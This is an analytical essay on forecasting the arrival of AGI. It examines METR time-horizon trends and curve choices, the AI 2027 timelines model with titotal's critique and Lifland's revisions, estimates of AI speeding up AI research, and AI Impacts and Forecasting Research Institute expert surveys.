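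That report about Astra also allows a rough check on the longer windows. An increase from 12 hours in February to 40 hours in September is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or about one every four months. This is close to METR's trend since 2023, slower than the trend since 2024, and much faster than the trend since 2019. This estimate relies on a single second-hand figure from a changed set of tasks, so it can't establish which window is right, but it is evidence against the most extreme choices.

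Secondhand accounts also mix up the windows. Newsroom America wrote that METR's original plot showed a doubling every four months, although the paper gave seven. A reader who put the four-month figure into the formula would roughly halve the wait.

### Three kinds of curve

The formula assumes exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long. On a chart whose vertical axis rises by equal multiples, exponential growth appears as a straight line. In superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the line bends upwards. Growth can also look exponential for years and then level off towards a ceiling, which may lie below the threshold.

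An invented example shows how much the choice matters. If the horizon again starts at 12 hours in February 2026, the first doubling takes 130.8 days, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches a working year in January 2028 instead of September 2028. However many doublings there are, their times never add up to more than ten times the first, so the curve passes every threshold, even a task of a million years, by early September 2029. If each doubling is only 5% shorter, the horizon reaches a working year four months later, in May 2028, but the curve doesn't pass every threshold until April 2033. Thezvi makes the general point in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can shift predicted dates dramatically.

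The forecast behind *AI 2027* relied partly on superexponential growth, and some reactions to METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic also extrapolate from an acceleration. Mother Jones quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". thezvi called it a "naive extrapolation" that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI by themselves, might be less than a year away. The qualifier "naive" is an important part of both claims, and the part people are most likely to drop when they repeat them.

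METR fits an exponential because, for models released from 2019 to March 2025, it fitted much better than linear growth in hours or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR also rejects a curve that levels off, because it has seen no slowdown. Without a slowdown, the ceiling is hard to locate, and small differences in the data produce very different estimates of it.

### Can the data tell the curves apart?

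An independent analyst who refitted METR's data, with models up to GPT-5.2, thinks they can't. The method comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students without assuming that all questions are equally hard. Each AI gets an ability score, and each task gets one score for difficulty and another for how sharply it separates strong AIs from weak ones. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human, but individual tasks can be harder or easier than others of the same length. METR first estimates each model's horizon and then fits a line through the results. The analyst estimated the horizons and the trend together, so that uncertainty about the horizons carried through to the trend.

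The analyst then tried four curves for how ability grows over time: one equivalent to an exponential horizon, two that turned out superexponential, and one that levelled off. All four matched the past almost equally well, but their predictions were far apart. Each had a Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and actual results, of 0.067. The levelling-off curve almost never reached a horizon of one month. For a horizon of 125 years at 80% success, an equal mix of the two superexponential curves gave an average date of around April 2031, and the exponential curve gave a date about 1.7 years later.

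A METR researcher replied that the analyst had left out the models from before 2023, and that some of the curves would probably fit the longer history badly. The researcher guessed that an exponential and a slightly superexponential curve would fit best. When the analyst added the older models, the four fits were even closer together. The longer series has a kink that no single smooth curve follows well, and the analyst doubted that such old models were much use for forecasting.

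The replies also discussed what "80% success" means, because tasks of the same length vary enormously in difficulty for AI. In the analyst's model, a task one standard deviation harder than average is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. An AI might therefore succeed 80% of the time on two-hour tasks of average difficulty but much less often on two-hour tasks picked at random. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon was about 110 minutes using tasks of average difficulty and about 5 minutes using random tasks, while METR's own figure was 42 minutes. A statistician who does some work with METR had built a similar model and agreed that the random-task definition was right, but got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. The statistician suspected that the analyst had treated errors in METR's guessed task lengths as real differences in difficulty.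 Switching definitions moved the analyst's 125-year date by less than a year, because even a large difference in the current horizon amounts to only a few doublings.

METR's comparison and the analyst's are compatible, because METR ruled out curves that differ drastically from an exponential, and the analyst's alternatives bend much more gently. The reply about older models was reasonable, but the refit didn't support it. Anyone who extends the line for several years therefore has to justify its shape with an argument about what drives progress, because a good fit to past data isn't enough.

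### Whether the trend will last

The simplest argument for continuing the line is that people who expected it to slow have mostly been wrong. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, for example, the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and the forecaster raised this to a median of 24, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks, and Astra has since reportedly reached the top of that range. But a trend without a known cause can stop without warning, and during the six years of steady doubling, AI companies also spent more and more on computing power and staff.

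The second argument is that companies are still increasing that spending. But if the economists Naam cites are right that faster-growing inputs explain much of the recent acceleration, the fast trend will last only as long as those inputs keep growing unusually fast.

Computing power for the largest training runs has been growing four- to fivefold a year, which can't continue forever. Five more years at that rate would multiply it by between 1,000 and 3,000. Chip factories and power plants take years to build, and someone has to pay for them. The best reply is that a limit that takes effect in 2029 would not change a forecast of 2027. According to Infobae, METR investigated Anthropic and saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would greatly slow progress over the next 12 months. METR had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible obstacles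 had changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic's redactions also cover the analysis of bottlenecks.

*metr time horizons now 10x year* gives a more specific reason to expect a slowdown. Horizons were growing about tenfold a year when it appeared, compared with about threefold before 2024, and it predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Much of the recent improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. While reinforcement learning used only a small part of a company's computing power, the company could expand it much faster than its total computing power. That is no longer possible once it takes up a sizable share. The argument is plausible, but a doubling time of about four months for Astra would fit noise as well as it would fit a mild slowdown. The post still expects AGI soon, with a median of three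 years.

The cost of running the models is a further worry. A model can often do better if it computes for longer on each task, but the user pays for that computation every time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices, up 62% from September. For the heaviest-using tenth it was at least $23,000. If longer horizons depend on spending like this, an AI might be able to do month-long tasks well before most employers would pay for it. On the other hand, OpenAI's researchers seem to think that the tools are worth a great deal. Asked what they would trade to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. (They work for the company that sells the tools, and none of them had to make the trade.)

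Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series on AI and computing power, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". If the horizon doubles every 88.6 days until the end of 2026 and then returns to the old pace of 196.5 days, the formula puts the 50% working-year date 13 months later, in December 2028 instead of November 2027. The working-month date moves by about a week, because nearly all the growth it requires happens before the slowdown. People who expect a slowdown and people who expect month-long tasks by early 2027 could therefore both be right.

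### Room for a desired answer

Someone who wants a particular date can get close to it using only accurate numbers. Extending the trend in models released since 2024 until they succeed at 50% of tasks that take a person a working month gives January 2027, and assuming an accelerating curve would make that date earlier. Using the data since 2019 and requiring an 80% success rate on tasks that take a working year gives November 2031. Assuming that the curve levels off can postpone the date indefinitely.

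Choosing which models to plot can have a similar effect. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's in-house capability index without the trend lines, then with only public models, and then with only the largest model family of each period. METR had concluded that the index was rising 1.9 times as fast as before. dprkay found that a one-off jump with Claude Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also matched the points quite well. The two readings put Anthropic's models at nearly the same level now, but they lead to different dates because a projection extends the growth rate without repeating the jump.

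The threshold is the easiest choice to bend, because the measurements don't determine which horizon would amount to AGI. A working month or a working year sounds natural because people are paid and reviewed on those schedules, but much office work consists of short tasks. As METR points out, solving a thousand one-hour problems is still a one-hour task done a thousand times. An AI with a horizon of a few hours might replace someone who does such work, if it were reliable enough. Other forecasters think the threshold has to be very high because benchmark tasks are so much tidier than real work. The 125-year horizon in the reanalysis comes from the AI Futures Project's forecast of an automated coder. At 2,000 hours a year, it is 1,500 times as long as a working month, but the trend since 2023 reaches it in March 2031, less than four years after reaching a working month.

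### Half of the long software tasks

Even if the arithmetic is exactly right, an AI that completes month-long software tasks half the time may still be far from doing most intellectual work as well as people do. METR has found similar exponential growth in other kinds of work, but from different starting points, some far lower. On the trend since 2023, a field with a time horizon 100 times shorter than software's would reach the month-long horizon about two years and five months after software does.

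Agents' success rates vary widely even within AI research. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of employees' research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By type of work, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. A single time horizon would average over these differences.

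Naam argues that the gap between benchmark and workplace is also widening, because from June to October OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Progress looks faster at lower success rates. In October the agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, while in March they completed only 23% of tasks half as long. At that level of reliability, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months. If both patterns hold, AIs' ability to occasionally finish long jobs is improving faster than their reliability on short ones. The dates in the table's 80% rows, which assume that both horizons double at the same pace, would then be too early for real work.

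Outside software the results are lower still. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, a test made up of long, realistic tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of them. Every model scored zero in law, and only one scored above zero in finance. These scores probably understate what the models can do. Safety filters blocked some of the work, and the start-ups that wrote the tasks sell training data to AI companies, so they have a reason to make the tasks hard. But any broad definition of AGI includes a lawyer's work, and no trend line for software tasks, whatever its window or curve, gives the date when an AI will be able to do that work.

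## What forecasting models add to the trend

A trend line shows when a measure will reach a given value. Someone still has to decide which value amounts to AGI, and to estimate how long AI will take to gain the abilities the benchmark leaves out and how much faster research will go once AI does part of it. Forecasting models put numbers on these judgments. Few of the numbers come from measurements, so anyone relying on a model's date needs to know which inputs it depends on most.

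### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, built an influential early model of this kind in 2020. Scott Alexander's retrospective, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reduces it to two questions, how quickly the AI industry is gaining computing power and how much of it AGI would take, whose answers give a date by simple division. Cotra took the growth rate from past figures and planned data centres, and allowed for better algorithms, which reduce the computation a given ability needs. Nobody had measured the requirement for AGI, so she estimated it using biological comparisons, or anchors. One was the computation a human brain does between birth and adulthood, another was the computation in all of evolution, and most of the rest were estimates for training a neural network of roughly the brain's size. The lowest and highest were about 17 orders of magnitude apart.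 Cotra weighted them by plausibility and got a median date for AGI of about 2050.

Later inputs made that date much earlier. By 2022, Cotra had shortened her own timeline to 2040, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten Podcast). Alexander thinks the premises held up impressively but the conclusion was twenty years too late. One likely reason is that algorithms improved faster than Cotra assumed. She expected the computation needed for a given ability to halve every two to three years, which makes it about 16 times smaller after a decade. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a later estimate that it falls to a third every year, which makes it about 59,000 times smaller after a decade. Training compute, growing at its recent rate, would take five or six years to make up the difference.

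This model had some influence on *AI 2027*. According to *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, Kokotajlo praised Cotra's framework but replaced the biology with his own estimate of the computation AGI requires. The post objects that this estimate was always the hard part.

### The two methods behind AI 2027

The timelines model published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that does the coding in AI research about 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a person. The main forecasters, Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, used two methods. That June, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal went through the code and explained it in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, which Lifland checked for factual errors.

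**Time-horizon extension** started from METR's 80% horizon, which the model set at 15 minutes in 2025, with a doubling time of 4.5 months. Each forecaster chose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months, and Lifland chose 10 years to allow for everything METR's tasks leave out. The model then added a few months for the AI to become cheap, and shortened the total time to account for AI speeding up research. It ran many times, drawing most inputs at random from a range, to produce a spread of dates.

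The forecasters also had to choose the curve. Lifland gave 45% to superexponential growth, about as much as to a plain exponential. In the superexponential version every doubling took 10% less time than the one before, so the time needed for n doublings was

4.5 months × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

The answer stays below 45 months however large n becomes. If we count a working year as 2,000 hours and ignore the research speed-up, a plain exponential reaches Jurkovic's threshold after 45 months and Lifland's after 73, while the superexponential curve reaches them after 29 and 37 months. Lifland's threshold is 80 times as high as Jurkovic's, but the superexponential curve takes only eight months longer to reach it, compared with 28 months longer for the plain exponential.

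**Benchmarks and gaps**, the authors' preferred method, first estimates when AI will match the best human score on RE-Bench, a METR test of machine-learning research tasks. It then runs the time-horizon calculation to a lower threshold, where AI can handle roughly 100-hour coding tasks with clear instructions and automatic tests. Finally, it adds time for each ability still missing, such as coping with very large codebases or working without ready-made feedback. By titotal's reading, the central estimates are about 18 months for the time-horizon step and 24.5 months for the gaps. The gap estimates are the part of the model that most directly addresses the complaint that benchmark tasks are too tidy, but they are guesses about a technology that doesn't exist yet, and titotal saw no good way to check them.

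Both methods then assume that AI speeds up research. In the model, research in 2025 ran at about 1.1 times its pace without AI, and this multiplier rose as AI approached the superhuman coder. Each simulated day therefore brought slightly more progress than the last, which made even the "exponential" branch superexponential. In Lifland's version of the second method, removing the speed-up made the median four years later.

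### titotal's critique

titotal's main objection was to the superexponential curve. A Reddit user had changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave mid-2026 as the most likely date and 2035 as the median. An AI sixty billion times worse at the outset should have made more difference than that. The authors had also treated the 10% figure as exactly known, although titotal found it to be one of the most influential inputs.

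Lifland and his coauthors had given several reasons for expecting such a curve. One was that AI companies now release their models sooner after training. titotal showed that this would make recent progress look faster than it was, and Lifland agreed to drop the argument. Another was that METR's trend had steepened since 2024, but a single change to a faster exponential would look the same. The most substantial reason was that going from week-long to year-long tasks may require fewer new skills than going from hour-long to week-long ones. Neither side had measured this, but titotal doubted it, because a beginner can follow tutorials through a week's job while a year's job takes experience, and because AI has far more examples of short tasks to learn from.

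The model also fit past data poorly. When extended backwards, its research speed-up implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up from AI tools was 3% to 30%. With both accelerations included, the central superexponential curve missed METR's historical points badly. titotal then fitted two accelerating three-parameter curves to those points. The fits were almost indistinguishable, but by 2030 one curve reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

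To show how much freedom there was in choosing a curve, titotal drew six, each with a plausible reason for trusting certain data points, and endorsed none of them.

| Curve | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential, each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s superexponential, with research speed-up | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
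| Gentler acceleration, fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

(Mid-2026 has since passed without a superhuman coder. The second row uses Jurkovic's central values, so it isn't the group's overall forecast.)

The write-up of the second method showed an S-shaped curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation never used it. It used date ranges that the forecasters entered themselves. The fitted curve implied that AI would match the best humans between early 2026 and early 2027, while Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The curve's ceiling was a guess, because estimating it from the data put it close to the scores AI had already reached.

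titotal also found that a graph on the *AI 2027* website, which Alexander and Kokotajlo had used to show that new AIs were keeping up with the prediction, didn't come from the model at all. Lifland ran the simulations again and agreed that the graph was not representative. Readers had been judging the forecast by how well new points fitted a line drawn to give a rough impression of it.

### Lifland's reply

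Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They conceded the mistakes, paid titotal a $500 bounty, and still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. Lifland said that if one accepted the rest of the model, removing all built-in superexponential growth would make their arrival by the end of 2027 much less likely, but still more than 10% likely.

He thought it reasonable to adjust inputs by intuition, since some of the most important factors have no data and would otherwise be left out. He had a good case for adjusting the RE-Bench ceiling. The free fit levelled off at a score of 0.5, but METR's own reference solutions already scored 1.0, so that fit couldn't be right whatever its statistical merits.

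His broader defence was that the model was the "least bad" one available. Publishing it let others see where the dates came from and criticise them, as titotal had just done, and gave other forecasters something to improve. This is a strong argument for publishing the model but a weaker one for believing its result, because a model can be better than its rivals and still be too imprecise to be very informative. One commenter objected that when experienced forecasters find curves to match their intuitions, they produce a different kind of evidence from a straightforward extrapolation. Another thought the calculation worked best as a check that the modellers' view of the future didn't contradict known trends.

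Lifland accepted part of this. He said he had tried not to tune the inputs to his existing beliefs but had probably done so to some extent, and he agreed that having so many free inputs was a reason to distrust the forecast. He had hesitated to add a prominent warning because outsiders might then dismiss the forecast as useless, and he wondered whether that was motivated reasoning. Whatever his motive, leaving out a warning because of its effect on readers is a decision about persuasion, and it affected how certain the forecast looked.

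### How the authors' dates have moved

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled that the timing in AI 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when its authors began writing. Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 by publication, in large part because of the model. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030, later than the December 2028 the model gave, because he expected the model to contain errors he hadn't found.

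In June 2025 Lifland released a revision that put the model's medians at 2029 or 2030, depending on the method, about two years later than before. It gave the 10% figure a range and described the research speed-up in more detail. It still put the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 at 25% to 40%.

The AI Futures Model replaced it on the last day of 2025. It follows AI research through the automation of coding, then the automation of "research taste" (judging which experiments are worth running), and finally a possible intelligence explosion. Its first milestone is the automated coder, a slightly easier target than the superhuman coder. Kokotajlo's median for this milestone was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. The new model put full automation of coding about three years later than the old one, mostly because its estimate of how much AI would help before that point was lower.

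In April 2026 the AI Futures Project brought the dates forward again, to mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. It had switched to METR's new task suite and added results for three new AIs. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The group also considered the fast growth in revenue from coding agents and gave a little weight to AI company researchers who expected automated research even sooner. A commenter on the project's post noticed that the new dates lay between the original ones and those of the previous winter.

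A rough calculation shows how much each reason contributed to the shift. METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6. If the horizon grows from there with a constant doubling time, Kokotajlo's old values give autumn 2031. The shorter doubling time moves the date to March 2030, and the lower threshold moves it to September 2029. So about three-quarters of the shift comes from a reading of new measurements and a quarter from changing what counts as arrival. Kokotajlo's actual median was more than a year earlier still, presumably mostly because of the model's two kinds of acceleration.

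The latest revision, from August 2026, again moved the dates slightly earlier, but it changed the method more. The AI Futures Project now admits that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and that people who disagree about the curve get vastly different dates. It therefore added two other ways of estimating the dates. One extrapolates AI company revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The other, which the project gives the most weight, extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

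In the simple version, the excess of uplift over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August, that the excess was doubling every 5 months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the model predicts an automated coder in May 2028. The full model also allows for AI becoming able to do some coding tasks later than others.

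A reader questioned whether this can work at all, because uplift multiplies the output of human engineers. With no engineers, the output is zero however large the uplift, and an automated coder has to work without them. The full model avoids this problem by assuming that the share of tasks AI can do will eventually reach 100%, but whether it will is what is in dispute.

All three routes gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. He also moved his date a month earlier because events seemed to be moving at about three-quarters of the pace in *AI 2027*. The agreement deserves less weight than he gave it, because the same people chose the inputs for every route and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before setting his own values. Lifland then set his final forecast later than the model's to allow for unknown errors and possible data shortages. The third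 forecaster, Brendan Halstead, lowered the model's probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

Some of the small shift in August might also come from the group's new condition that development goes "as fast as is technically feasible", which it didn't consistently apply to its earlier dates. In September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down, so the condition already matters in practice.

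### How strong the research loop is

Every version of the model relies on AI speeding up AI research, whether or not the acceleration is self-sustaining. Cunningham and his colleagues call it self-sustaining if it would continue even after companies stopped adding staff and computing power. In most fields new ideas get harder to find, so progress slows if effort stays constant. For acceleration to sustain itself, AI's contribution has to more than offset that slowdown.

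Cunningham and colleagues write the condition as a product of three quantities that has to exceed 1:

- **The return to research**, meaning how fast algorithms improve for a given growth in research effort. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year while the inputs to research have also roughly tripled, so they put this at 1.
- **The effect of better algorithms on ability.** Each 2.7-fold improvement in efficiency is worth about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
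- **The effect of ability on research**, which is the increase in effective research effort for each additional point. They have almost no direct evidence for this.

The loop would sustain itself if each additional point made Anthropic's research about 15% more productive (1 divided by 6.5). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from one to the other would have to produce that gain. To estimate the actual gain, they spread the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. That comes to only 9% per point, even though they think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate.

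The result is quite sensitive to the numbers used. If research inputs had been quadrupling instead of tripling, the threshold would be 19%. A twelvefold gain over the same 16 points would just reach 15%. Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold gain in the polls that METR discounted, but they were describing newer, more capable AIs, so the gain per point would be smaller. Cunningham and colleagues also think the effect is probably getting stronger, and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

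A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. The values above give a loop strength of 0.56. Under the same equations, if inputs grow steadily, abilities would eventually improve 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times as fast as they would without the loop. Someone can therefore believe that AI has doubled the pace of research without believing in an intelligence explosion.

Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical. He calculates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, while the 9% estimate implies that it would have to be less than twice as strong. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, Naam's range corresponds to a real productivity gain of about 1.3 to 1.6 times over those 16 points, whereas they used a gain of 4 times. Naam's range is a plausible reading of the evidence if one discounts engineers' self-reports. He still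 expects very fast progress, and points out that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

Anthropic has a stake in how much AI speeds up its work, because it has said it will have certain protections against theft and closer monitoring of its AI development in place by the time AI doubles its pace of progress. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic concluded in its August risk report that its models had not reached that point. Its estimate of the speed-up then rose from at least 1.5 times in the document released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, thezvi notes, to 1.7 in the one for Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate in November was 1.9, and Infobae reports that it was higher because METR included unreleased models.

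Cotra reads METR's findings and Anthropic's policy as showing that the company has already crossed its line. The evidence doesn't quite settle this. METR's range includes values well below two, and its own team had some disagreements, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. If dprkay is right that there was a single jump and then slower growth, the sustained pace would be below double. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts many of METR's conclusions, adds that it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up research, and promises that the company will do its own analysis against its policy. The August finding is now the weaker evidence because it is older and comes from the company that the line would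 bind.

Even a clear doubling in the speed of research would not settle the dispute between Naam and the forecasters, which is about whether faster research would keep speeding itself up. The doubling would also be in abilities that are easy to test. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, AI progress is more likely to accelerate in narrow skills such as software and mathematics than in broad abilities. AI might become extremely good at improving benchmark scores while remaining poor at finding the breakthroughs that would let it learn new kinds of work. A model that predicts AGI from a speed-up in coding relies on the narrow gains spreading to broader abilities.

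### Changing the data, then the assumptions

The Reddit user's experiment with nanoseconds suggests a check that anyone can apply to a published model. The first step is to change the measurements, within their margin of error or well beyond it, while keeping the assumptions fixed. The second is to restore the measurements and change the assumptions one at a time, within the range that informed people defend. If the date changes little with the measurements but a lot with the assumed curve, it mostly reflects the forecaster's beliefs about the curve. Those beliefs may be right, but the model's data do little to support them.

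The superexponential branch of the *AI 2027* model did badly on this check. The simple uplift model of August 2026 gives a different result. The table changes one of Kokotajlo's inputs at a time, using alternatives that the AI Futures Project itself discusses.

| Input changed | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None (uplift 2, doubling in 5 months, threshold 20) | May 2028 |
| Present uplift 4, from Anthropic's staff survey | September 2027 |
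| Present uplift 1.2, upper end of a METR study | May 2029 |
| Present uplift 1.04, lower end of the same study | April 2030 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months, from staff surveys | November 2027 |
| Threshold 32, from the full model | September 2028 |

Changing the assumed present uplift moves the forecast date by more than two and a half years, while changing the threshold moves it by only four months. It is an improvement that the forecast depends more on uplift, because researchers can measure uplift today, whereas nobody can observe the time horizon of an AI that doesn't exist. But the available measurements disagree badly. METR thinks its study understated the effect because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part, and Anthropic's staff were estimating their own productivity. The 5-month doubling time also relies on people's judgments. Staff surveys suggested about 3.5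 months after a correction for an unusually strong model, and Kokotajlo lengthened it partly in deference to the impressions of Lifland and another researcher.

The table does not vary the assumption that the uplift will keep growing exponentially until engineers are unnecessary. If the uplift levels off at 10 because people still have to decide what to build, the automated coder never arrives, whatever today's figure is. Better data could narrow the other uncertainties. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI, and how quickly their algorithms improve. They also want randomised trials of how much a more capable AI adds to researchers' output.

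## Asking experts, superforecasters and crowds

Every forecasting model needs somebody's judgement for its most important inputs. In expert elicitation, organisers skip the model and ask people directly for probabilities or dates. The results depend heavily on whom they invite, how they word the question, whether they ask for a year or a probability, how they combine the answers, and whether anyone scores them. News reports tend to present the results simply as what "experts think".

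### How a survey arrives at a year

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the best-known surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023 it wrote to around 20,000 people, everyone it could contact who had recently published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 responded, a rate of 15%. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, defends them in *FAQ* (2025). She explains that the invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that it wouldn't especially attract people worried about AI. AI Impacts paid respondents for taking part, with no reward for accuracy.

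Each respondent got a random selection of the questions. 1,714 people dated high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), at which machines do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 774 dated the full automation of labour. Half the respondents named the years by which they would give a milestone a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The other half gave the probability that it would arrive within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through each person's three points and averaged the curves:

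F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N

Here F₁(t) is the first respondent's probability that the milestone arrives by year t, and N is the number of respondents. The published date is the year F reaches 50%.

Averaging gives a confident minority a lot of influence over the early years. If one respondent in ten were certain of HLMI by 2027 and the rest ruled it out, the average would show a 10% chance by 2027, although the typical respondent gave it none. The 10% chance by 2027 reported in the 2023 survey could come from many researchers who each allowed a small chance or from a few who were nearly sure, so it doesn't show what a typical researcher believes. The Forecasting Research Institute instead reports the middle respondent's answer, which a few extreme answers barely affect.

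The margin of error around the average shrank between 2022 and 2023 because almost four times as many people answered. Grace and colleagues point out that the answers had not converged.

### What the wording does to the date

In 2023, respondents who named a year for a 50% chance of HLMI put it 17 years away, in about 2040, while those who gave probabilities for set periods put it 34 years away, in about 2057. Both groups used the same definition, and respondents were randomly assigned to them. Question format had the same effect in 2016 and 2022. The headline date of 2047 comes from pooling the two groups, which is a reasonable compromise, but nobody knows which group is closer to the truth.

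The gap between HLMI and full automation of labour is larger still, and it has appeared in every round:

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The earlier questions about particular jobs may explain some of it. The final one asked respondents to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and say when machines could do it. After giving a year for that job, they would be unlikely to choose an earlier year for all jobs.

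Grace and colleagues also estimated timelines indirectly. They asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it, then extrapolated at that pace. The median projection was 19 years. This one survey therefore gives estimates of 17, 19, 24, 34 and 93 years, and a figure quoted from it means little without the question used to produce it.

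People without technical training may be even easier to sway. In an earlier study by the Forecasting Research Institute, college graduates estimated the risk that AI poses to humanity's existence. Adding examples of the odds of rare events to the question lowered their answers by a factor of nearly a million. The effect is probably smaller for AI researchers, who are more used to numbers, but the gap between 17 and 34 years shows that they aren't immune.

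A looser definition and a different sample can produce very different results. In the Cybernews poll that Playtech reported, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five, so two-thirds put AGI no more than five years away. But 52.4% also thought that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% held both views. Those respondents either expect the breakthrough very soon or answered the two questions without comparing them.

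### The survey of December 2024

For its latest round, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and got 2,052 replies, about 10%, according to Portfolio. It removed people it had invited by mistake and analysed the remaining 1,580 replies. The results came out in September 2026, 21 months after the respondents answered. Their answers predate the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first model in METR's table with a time horizon of an hour.

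These surveys give little support to the claim that AGI is always thirty years away. The expected wait for HLMI fell by 27 years in 8, from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years at the end of 2024. An older survey also suggests that timelines have shortened. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a one-in-two chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050. Those dates are close to the newest one, but they were for a much easier target, an AI that could do most jobs as well as a typical person.

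Both dates have moved earlier only since 2022, though. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved by one year, and the date for full automation moved 28 years further into the future. Four surveys are too few to show whether this shift is a trend or a reaction to ChatGPT, which came out between the second and third surveys.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

AI Impacts invites a new set of people each time, so its dates can change because different people answered. It checked for this when it expanded from two publication venues to six in 2023, and found that researchers from the original two had very similar views to the whole sample. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids the problem by surveying the same experts, its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, roughly every month. It also puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, whom it selects for their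 accuracy in past forecasting tournaments.

In a survey round between 20 April and 11 May 2026, superforecasters and experts both gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the superforecasters' median year was 2047 and the experts' was 2050, with the experts giving a 75% chance by 2065.

This definition requires AGI to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single profession where AI lags could delay the date for years. But the Forecasting Research Institute is inconsistent about the target. A footnote to the same announcement describes AGI as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That requires a higher level of performance, but it allows exceptions, which the first definition does not.

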